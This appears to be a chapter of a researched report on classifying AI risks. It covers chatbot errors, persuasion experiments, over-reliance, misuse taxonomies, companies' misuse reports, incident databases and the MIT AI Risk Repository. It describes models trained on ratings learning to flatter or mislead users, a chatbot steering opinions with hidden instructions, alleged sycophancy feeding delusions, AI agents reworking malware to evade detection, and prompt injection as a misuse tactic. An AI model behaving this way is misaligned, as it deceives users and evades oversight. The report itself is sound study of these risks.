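The best evidence is on errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become less likely to fabricate information, but even leading ones still give confident wrong answers to short factual questions at significant rates. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions that researchers asked. This figure isn't the share of patients harmed by chatbot advice, because it depends on the choice of questions and many people won't follow the advice. The study is from before December 2025, so newer models may do better. In both this study and the dosing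 study by Hambrick and colleagues, error rates were much too high for anyone to use the medical answers unchecked.

Tests can also miss errors that appear in ordinary use. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In a separate study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

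Many errors can also together affect society. Maham and Küspert cite an experiment in which a model answered less accurately when the user seemed less educated. Each wrong answer is a malfunction, but if millions of people used such a model, those with the least education would get the worst information and existing gaps could widen. Someone applying the three questions in order would classify this as a malfunction and never reach the question about scale.

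Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to reduce errors, such as training a model on difficult inputs. Even combined, these methods do not make a model reliable enough for critical uses, so a hospital still needs its pharmacist.

### Manipulation, with and without a manipulator

Bengio and colleagues put manipulation under misuse, but they also discuss manipulation that nobody planned. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for flattering or misleading people. A chatbot that learns to do this against its developer's wishes is malfunctioning, while a fraudster who asks the same chatbot for a manipulative message is misusing it. It would be a systemic risk if people met so much manipulative content that they stopped trusting any source of information.

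Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion relies on honest arguments that the person can accept. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. Most experiments measure only how far people's opinions move, which avoids the question. The table gives results from the 2026 report, in percentage points.

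| Task | Participants | Change with AI | Change with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a chatbot about policy issues | 76,977 | 12 | Not tested |
| Reading a text about policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Reading political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Discussing trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Discussing a conspiracy theory they believed | 2,190 | 16.5 (less belief) | Not tested |
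| Writing about social media with AI suggestions | 1,506 | 13 | Not tested |

The experiments used different measures, so the rows are not a ranking. Together, the experiments show that AI can be about as persuasive as the people it was compared with, at least when participants pay attention. This persuasion isn't necessarily harmful, since the conversations about conspiracy theories made people's beliefs more accurate, and the effect was still there two months later.

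Outside experiments, people can close the chat window, and they hear from others who disagree. Getting a message to people often costs more than writing it. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI was widespread or effective in the real world. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, although nobody knows how much AI-generated content went unflagged.

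A longer field experiment supports their caution. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had hidden instructions to steer people's opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose the subject partly because it can be raised in many conversations, and they tried hard to ensure participants received the arguments. After eight weeks, people's views had barely changed.

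The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,406 people each had a single open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their position. Their views moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale (0.36 standard deviations), ten times the effect of the hidden campaign.

The hidden campaign best fits the definition of manipulation, because participants did not know what the chatbot was trying to do. In the open conversation, people could recognise the arguments and decide whether to accept them. Large effects from open conversations are therefore weak evidence that chatbots can manipulate people covertly.

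Hidden influence sometimes works, though. In the writing experiment in the table, fewer than 30% of participants noticed that the AI's suggestions were biased, yet participants' opinions moved by 13 points. One likely reason is that they were already writing about the subject, whereas the stealth chatbot had to introduce universal basic income into conversations about other things. If this is right, people are most vulnerable to covert manipulation when they ask a chatbot for help with the question on which someone wants to influence them, so a biased answer to "Who should I vote for?" would be a greater threat than political remarks in a recipe.

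Changed opinions are also only part of the harm. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used petitions, among other things, to measure what people did as well as what they thought, and found sizable effects on behaviour. A register entry for manipulation should therefore name the harmful action, such as sending money or signing something, because a measured shift in opinion may not lead to it.

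### Over-reliance and emotional dependence

Over-reliance makes malfunctions more dangerous, but Bengio and colleagues discuss it mainly as a risk to autonomy, and therefore as a systemic risk. This classification makes sense because people can rely too much even on a chatbot that makes no mistakes.

In one experiment, 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't reduce that effort, but the company could, for instance by putting the source of a dose next to the figure so that the doctor doesn't have to search for it.

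People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Three months after a group of clinicians began using AI to help find tumours, their ability to find them without it was about 6% lower. A survey of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. However, participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike thinking through problems may use AI more.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* because they assigned students to different tools at random. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing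 the answer, and some without AI. They all then took a test on the same material without AI.

| Group | Correct practice problems, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| ChatGPT that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

These results, from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, show that good practice results can be misleading. Students with ordinary ChatGPT seemed to be learning faster than those without AI, but they had learned less. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worried about people using such tools as "a crutch" and never building basic skills. The hints prevented the loss in learning, but students who received them did no better on the test than those who had practised alone. The trial covered only a few sessions, so it can't show whether the difference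 would grow over a school year or disappear once teachers adjusted.

Emotional dependence is harder to study because researchers can't ethically try to make people dependent. OpenAI analysed its own data and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. That would be about a million people, based on the figure of 700 million weekly users given by Bengio and colleagues. They describe dependence as involving intense craving, submission and self-deception, which is more than attachment, so the number of dependent users could be much smaller. OpenAI's classification could also have missed people.

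The same analysis found signs of acute mental health crises, such as psychosis or mania, in about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people. This shows that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT made them ill.

Some studies of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation, link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The link between heavy use and loneliness may also arise because lonely people seek out AI companions. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use, and conclude that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

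These harms fit badly under the third question. A student who copies answers from ChatGPT learns less even if nobody else uses it, and a person can become dependent on an AI companion that has only ten users. But job losses across an industry happen only when many employers adopt AI. "Systemic risk" thus includes some harms that require widespread use and others that would just become more common with it.

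The distinction matters for deciding who should act. A company can change a tutor so that it gives hints, and a school can choose that version, but neither can do much about unemployment across the economy. A company that sees over-reliance labelled "systemic" in its register may conclude that the problem is the government's, when it could fix much of it by changing its own product.

Over-reliance would be systemic in the full sense if so many people lost the ability to make decisions without AI that society might no longer be able to oversee the AI systems running important services. Bengio and colleagues call such effects highly speculative. Their entry on loss of control covers only systems that actively undermine oversight. They cover gradual loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions, partly in the section on autonomy, so the material on how humans might lose control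 of AI is split between two categories.

### Harm from a chatbot that works as designed

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight states filed separately but coordinated their cases, and the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so the suits should not count as independent findings.

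The states' allegations, which no court has yet decided, cover all three of the threats above. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing users' delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. They also accuse OpenAI of coaching users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. They claim that the company deceived adults as well (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), and they object to its "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

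OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards to its existing parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company".

Some of the allegations are easy to sort. Dangerous medical advice is a malfunction, and a person who plans a shooting with ChatGPT's help is misusing it. The claim about delusions is harder to sort. Suppose, as the states allege, that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be agreeable, and that the chatbot kept agreeing with a user who was losing touch with reality. The user intended no harm, and by the states' account OpenAI was seeking trust and engagement, so the answer to the first question is no. The chatbot was agreeable, as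 OpenAI intended, so it is doubtful whether it failed. The harm to that user also doesn't depend on how many other people use ChatGPT.

All three answers could therefore be no, which leaves the threat without a category. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, but a company still has to put the threat somewhere. It could call the behaviour a malfunction on the grounds that no developer wants its chatbot to feed delusions, whatever it wanted in other conversations. That would send the problem to the people who train the model, but it would also make a deliberate product choice look like a technical fault, and the managers who made the choice might never have to reconsider it.

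The states avoid this difficulty by relying on consumer protection law, under which a company can be liable for misleading people about its product. They don't need to show whether each harm came from an error, a malicious user or widespread adoption. If they win, OpenAI could be responsible even for some harms that would count as misuse, and so as the user's responsibility, under the three questions.

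## Misuse tactics classified from incident reports

Misuse includes both a student making a fake nude picture of a classmate and a spy stealing a ministry's emails, and anyone who wants to prevent both needs to know how each uses AI. In 2021, DeepMind's team had to anticipate such cases because it knew of nobody who had used a large language model to defraud someone. By 2024, journalists had reported enough cases for researchers to classify what people had done.

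### How researchers sorted 191 cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classifies tactics for misusing generative AI, which includes chatbots as well as systems that produce images, audio and video. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, first drafted a list of tactics from research on malicious uses. It then collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, partly with a tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources and partly by searching news sites and blogs by hand. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, it had 191 left.

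Two of the researchers read each report independently and noted the tactics it described. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed, and they changed or added categories as patterns appeared. Every category is therefore based on a real case or a research demonstration, but the list leaves out any tactic that no researcher or journalist has noticed yet.

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI in ways that may lead to harm, together with attacks on the AI systems themselves. They leave out malfunctions, so Claude's wrong dose would not appear in their data. But the user doesn't have to intend harm. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people who had died in school shootings, hoping to make Congress act on gun violence. Marchal and colleagues count this as misuse, though it would not be misuse under the three questions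 about cause, because the groups presumably meant to do good.

The paper's main division is between tactics that exploit what a model can do, such as having a chatbot write a fraudulent email, and tactics that compromise the model, such as corrupting the data it learns from. A fraudster who breaks through the chatbot's safeguards to get the email does both, and the team could record more than one tactic for each case. The paper names ten exploitation tactics. It says there are eight compromise tactics, but its table lists nine.

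Half of the exploitation tactics involve realistic depictions of people. The classification separates them by whether the person is real, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how it is used. Phone calls in President Biden's voice that seemed intended to stop people from voting count as "impersonation". An altered photograph of real protesters counts as "appropriated likeness", and fake social media accounts in the names of invented people count as "sockpuppeting".

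Non-consensual sexual images of adults and child sexual abuse material have their own categories, partly because content policies generally forbid both regardless of use, which lets a moderator act on the image alone.

### Goals and tactics in 2023 and early 2024

Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting a model's capabilities. Almost all the attacks on models were demonstrations or tests by researchers. The two exceptions were a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data and a chatbot without the usual restrictions.

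The table shows some of the goals, with the tactic that people used most often for each.

| Goal | Uses of a tactic | Share of all uses | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Impersonation (20) |
| Making money from products and services | 51 | 20.5% | Producing or spreading content in bulk (14) |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Impersonation (22) |
| Research and testing | 37 | 14.9% | Prompt injection, or manipulating a model's instructions (11) |
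| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Sexual images without consent (8) |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% | Producing or spreading content in bulk (2) |

These percentages are shares of 249 recorded uses of a tactic, so a scam that combined three tactics counts three times. Marchal and colleagues mistakenly describe the percentages as shares of reported cases.

Impersonation was the most common tactic. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million to scammers who had used AI to impersonate several colleagues on a video call. Most cases required very little technical skill, although the paper gives no percentage. Impersonation scams, forgery and fake personas are older than generative AI, which made them cheaper and available to more people.

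Much of this misuse has little to do with chatbots. The team recorded which medium each exploitation tactic used, and text accounted for only 78 of 258 entries, including 3 of the 56 under impersonation. Text made up a larger share of the entries for fake personas (18 of 48) and bulk content production (24 of 44). A text chatbot maker that copied the team's ranking into its own register would probably worry too much about impersonation and too little about bulk content.

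Developers can prevent some misuse by removing harmful material from the training data or having the model refuse certain requests. This works less well against deception, so Marchal and colleagues also recommend measures for potential victims, such as "prebunking", which teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they encounter it. They think restricting a capability may be justified when the risk is high and other measures are not enough.

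Some of the uses probably broke no rule. For example, politicians cloned their own voices to address voters in the voters' native languages without properly disclosing that they had used AI. A company that looks only for violations of its terms of service would not record this, even though voters might feel deceived.

### Fraud, influence and hacking since 2025

These figures end in March 2024 and are now out of date, because chatbots have since become able to work as agents, carrying out long series of tasks with software tools. AI companies publish more recent reports on the misuse they find on their own services.

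**Fraud** still mostly takes familiar forms, and criminals have tended to add AI to work they were already doing. Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that supplied fake identities. Romance scams are also among the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its scams more efficient and free of errors.

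**Covert influence campaigns** make up four of OpenAI's eight case studies from February 2026. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran, as well as comment spam apparently from the Philippines. These cases show that people try to sway opinion with chatbots, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that such attempts work outside experiments.

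**Cyber operations** have changed the most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, and when security products detected its malware, AI agents reworked it until it escaped detection. Other attackers, whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the criminal collective ShinyHunters, stole data and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

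A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer reliably infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, roughly how well users coordinated the AI's work, had replaced technical skill as the difference between low-risk and high-risk users. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the findings, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts used AI to develop tools for attacks.

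In the media reports that Marchal and colleagues studied, cyberattacks accounted for 3 of 249 uses of a tactic. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the source of the reports also matters. A journalist can see a fake video of a politician but rarely knows whether a hacker used a chatbot, whereas the company that runs the chatbot can read the hacker's requests.

### What an AI company can see

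An AI company can see the requests, answers and accounts on its own service, sometimes before anyone has become a victim, but it usually can't see what happens next. Someone who asks for a hundred comments might post them on another company's social network or never post them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and some use different AI models for different parts of an operation. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other models. OpenAI could not have known from the conversations alone whether anyone made the videos or watched them.

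Reports from different companies can fill some of these gaps. The group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft had reported on this method in July 2026, and Anthropic could add what the group had used Claude for. Microsoft is well placed to study what reaches victims' computers because it makes Windows, one of the systems the group attacked, while Anthropic is better placed to study how the attackers prepare.

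A company may not know who is making a request, even on its own service. One of the extortionists stole an access key for an AI service from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have looked to the AI company like they came from a legitimate customer.

The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic says that its case studies are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They fall into seven areas:

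- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers

The number of cases in each area can't show whether fraud is more common than espionage. The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample, but they cover only cyber misuse that Anthropic caught.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no operation in this period that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and they may well have deterred attackers. But anyone skilled enough to get past the safeguards might also have escaped detection.

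### Describing attackers before releasing a model

A company can't monitor a model in this way once it has released the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore argues that developers should specify which attackers they worry about before they test a model.

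Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A developer would choose a level for each attribute and then design a test to match. For instance, a test showing that trained biologists gain little from a model is weak evidence about beginners, who might gain much more.

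Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers write before a trial, which stop them from choosing a convenient analysis once they have seen the results. Similarly, a developer whose model turned out to help small, well-funded groups could not decide afterwards that it had only been concerned about lone amateurs.

Developers already describe attackers, but often vaguely. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Two developers could easily disagree about what "moderately-resourced" means. Zhang's scheme would require developers to specify an attacker's money, organisation and available time.

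This matters more for open-weight models now that they are nearly as capable as closed ones. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model.

Zhang's first attribute is still useful despite Anthropic's finding about skill. The finding makes it harder to infer the attacker from the attack, but Zhang starts with a particular attacker and asks what the model adds. If AI can supply the skill, a developer should pay more attention to the attacker's remaining limits, such as money and time.

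The six attributes leave out the attacker's aims. This may not matter much in a test, because the task already implies an aim, such as breaking into a network. It matters more when a developer tries to predict which targets people will choose, since a spy and an extortionist with the same resources would probably attack different organisations. The scheme also covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer would need another way to describe fraudsters and propagandists, whose goals accounted for nearly half of the uses that Marchal and colleagues recorded.

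### Why news databases can't show how common misuse is

Public incident databases seem better suited to measuring frequency because they collect cases continuously and publish totals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It held about 17,629 records in mid-September 2026 and about 19,438 by 28 November, an increase of roughly 24 a day.

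The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI. An event is an "incident" if AI has led to harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The monitor covers every kind of AI, including military drones, and every cause of harm, so chatbot misuse is only part of the total.

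Many records describe no harm. Of 17 records from 26 and 27 November 2026, ten were hazards, including a bank's forecast of job losses and a warning from the Pope about military AI. The total therefore rises when prominent people talk about the dangers of AI. The classifications can also be doubtful. The monitor classed the software company SAP's layoff plans as an incident, although SAP was only considering them.

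The records also vary widely in how much they cover. One covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, and another covers a single manipulated video of Spain's prime minister. One event can produce several records. The OECD says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, and two records dated 12 September 2026 seem to describe the same call by AI executives to slow down development.

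The AI Incident Database, which TIME reporter Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, is much smaller than the OECD's monitor. It recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the cybersecurity blog RockCyber. The OECD's monitor would add 362 records in about two weeks at its autumn 2026 pace. Both databases rely on the news, so the gap mainly reflects what they count and how they search.

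How hard people search can also change a total. The AI Incident Database added 109 records between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of the work went into finding older incidents the database had missed, with concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists another 148 records for May to July. The increase could reflect more incidents, more searching or both.

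A case of misuse enters either database only if somebody notices the harm and recognises that AI was involved, and a journalist then reports it. Suppose 1,000 AI-assisted frauds happen every year. If newspapers report 2% of them one year and 4% the next, the number of records doubles from 20 to 40 without any change in fraud. The OECD says incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in records may come from journalists writing more about AI.

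Some kinds of misuse are also much more likely than others to make the news. Marchal and colleagues expect the media to favour sensational cases and those that directly affect what people see and hear. A fake video of a president gets reported, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent letter may never find out that a chatbot wrote it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. These shares show what the media pay attention to, but a theme's share can fall while the harm increases.

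A company can therefore cite a news report in its risk register as evidence that people use a tactic, but it needs other evidence to estimate how likely the tactic is. Such evidence is scarce even for hacking, which companies have studied closely. The OECD's December 2026 blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* points out that we may know AI can help with some cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe it will make cyberattacks.

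Marchal and colleagues suggest that the AI industry should pool anonymised data, as the aviation industry does for safety. Companies might then share data on the covert and unremarkable misuse that journalists never hear about.

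## The MIT repository: pooling risk lists and checking which risks laws cover

Anyone can pool threat lists because many are public, whereas companies would have to agree to pool their data on misuse. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions did this in the AI Risk Repository, a free database of 1,725 entries from 74 threat lists. The team sorted the entries into common categories, so a reader can see what any one list leaves out. Researchers have since used the same categories to check which risks laws and policies mention.

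### How the team built the repository

The same word often means different things in different threat lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A company that copied two lists into its risk register might mistake two separate threats for duplicates.

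In April 2024, the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. It also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 documents. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant papers in a row, and they left 9,343 documents unscreened.

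This shortcut nearly made them miss a paper that they already knew was important. The software had put it several thousand places further down the queue, and they reached it only after switching to a different model, which ranked it in the first two. They would have been less likely to notice the mistake if nobody on the team had known the paper.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and nine from experts. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122, and 31 of those qualified. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks across places and industries. This rule excludes lists for a single field, so Slattery and colleagues advise readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to consult specialised lists too, as the hospital app's team would need to do.

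Five researchers then copied the categories and subcategories from each list into the database, staying close to the original wording. A category and its subcategory count as separate entries, and the same threat can appear in many lists, including several versions of DeepMind's list. The 1,725 entries therefore describe far fewer distinct threats.

Three researchers coded the entries, usually with one person deciding on each. They coded each entry by what it said, even if its author had probably meant something more specific. About one entry in seven was too vague to code or did not describe a risk. One list, for example, included "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

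### Why one classification was not enough

Some of the lists explain how a risk arises, with entries such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others name a hazard or harm, such as misuse. The team could not fit both kinds of entry into one scheme, because a developer's mistake might lead to a privacy leak, a biased hiring tool or a wrong dose. It therefore tried to classify every entry twice, once by cause and once by domain.

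For each classification, the researchers started from an existing scheme, coded some entries and changed the categories to fit the entries that didn't fit. They repeated this until the categories stopped changing. The classification by cause began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which describes ways an AI system could become dangerous. It now records three factors.

| Factor | What the coder asks | Share of coded entries |
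|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Did whoever caused it expect this outcome while pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | After 62%, before 13%, both or unclear 25% |

"Intentional" here is broader than misuse. It covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including a goal pursued by an AI. The factors are also independent of each other, which helps classify the American states' claim that OpenAI's agreeable chatbot fed users' delusions. That threat didn't fit any category under the three questions about cause, but a coder could record it as human, unintentional and after deployment. Unlike "malfunction", those codes reflect the company's decision.

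The classification by domain began as DeepMind's 2022 list. The entries that didn't fit its categories were most often about the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or poor governance. The team revised the categories to include them, which resulted in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
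| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
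| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

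Starting from an existing scheme saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also influences how they see everything else. "Human-computer interaction" is still one of the seven domains, although DeepMind's own researchers dropped that heading in 2023.

The domains overlap, but the coders put each entry only in the subdomain that fitted best. The wrong dose of meropenem could reasonably go in three subdomains. "False or misleading information" includes physical harm from false beliefs, "lack of capability" includes errors in critical applications, and "over-reliance" includes inappropriate use in a medical emergency. A hospital team that searched only one of these would miss relevant entries in the other two.

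### Over-reliance, coded both ways

Over-reliance is easy to place by domain because it has its own subdomain. The definition covers users who treat AI as human, or who trust or rely on it so much that they become dependent or expect the wrong things of it. Lost skills are harder to place. The next subdomain, on human agency, includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", which may better describe what could happen to students who let ChatGPT do their mathematics.

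The codes for cause depend on how someone describes the threat. Here are four descriptions that all fit the over-reliance subdomain, with the codes the definitions suggest.

| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor and a chatbot together let a wrong dose through | Other (interaction) | Unintentional | After deployment |
| A chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist, and users believe it | AI | Unclear | After deployment |
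| A company makes its chatbot as hard as possible to give up | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| A fraudster exploits people's trust in a companion chatbot | Human | Intentional | After deployment |

The hospital could deal with the first threat by requiring a second check. The developer could deal with the second by training the model not to make the claim. The company in the third would have to change its product, perhaps because a regulator forced it to. In the fourth, whoever runs the model could cut off the fraudster's access. A register that recorded only "over-reliance" would list these as one threat, probably with one owner.

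Timing adds little here, because people can't rely too much on a chatbot before they have access to it. The last two descriptions have identical codes, although one concerns a company's product and the other a criminal. The codes narrow down where to look for a remedy but don't show who is responsible. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether people outside their team would choose the same codes.

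### How much a single list leaves out

The first version of the repository, from August 2024, drew on 43 lists and had 23 subdomains. The average list mentioned 34% of the subdomains, and the fullest mentioned 70%. In its announcement, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, warned that even the most thorough list left out about 30% of the risks.

Version 4, the source of the current figures, came out on 4 December 2025. It added nine lists, including one from MITRE that deals specifically with public chatbots, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). MITRE studied 135 real incidents and linked the risks to mitigations, so its list is probably a better starting point for a chatbot maker than most of the other 73.

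There are now 24 subdomains, and the average list mentions only eight of them (33%), while the narrowest mentions one. Adding 31 lists has hardly changed the average, although the fullest list now mentions 20 subdomains (83%).

A low score isn't necessarily a fault. For example, there is little reason for a list of risks from language models to include robots. The percentage also gives every subdomain equal weight, so omitting AI welfare would lower the score of a bank's list as much as omitting fraud.

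Many of the repository's lists leave out whole subdomains. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the 65 lists it then held, 51% mentioned disinformation and influence at scale, 40% fraud and targeted manipulation, 37% false information and 32% over-reliance. A chatbot maker that picked one of these lists at random would have had about a two in three chance of finding nothing on over-reliance.

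These figures reflect what authors chose to write about. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, so readers can't use the figures to judge whether disinformation is a greater danger than over-reliance.

### Pooling the mitigations

Some of the same researchers have also pooled proposals for reducing AI risks. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into four categories with 23 subcategories. The last column below applies each category to over-reliance in the hospital app.

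| Category | Some of its subcategories | Possible use in the hospital app |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board oversight; protection for whistleblowers | A senior clinician decides which questions the app may answer |
| Technical and security | Model alignment; content safety controls | The app shows no dose unless the database lookup succeeds |
| Operational process | Staged deployment; monitoring after release | One ward tries the app first, and staff track how often doctors check its doses |
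| Transparency and accountability | Incident reporting; user rights | The maker tells hospitals about every wrong dose it learns of |

The researchers tried sorting the mitigations by the risk they address, but other arrangements fit more of them. Four of the 13 documents do not link their mitigations to risks. As a result, someone who has identified over-reliance can't just look up the mitigations for it. The database gives each mitigation's name and usually a description, and the reader has to work out which threats it would help with.

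Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations. The researchers also chose the documents themselves instead of searching systematically, so the size of a category is weak evidence of how common or useful its mitigations are. Even familiar terms can vary in meaning between documents. "Red teaming", for example, usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the documents differ on who should do it and how.

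Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract mitigations but found them unreliable. The models sometimes invented mitigations, merged them or left them out. They were more useful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion.

### Using a language model to score a thousand documents

Researchers who wanted to know which risks laws and policies cover had to check a thousand documents for 24 kinds of risk, which takes a long time. The documents came from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs the archive, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*.

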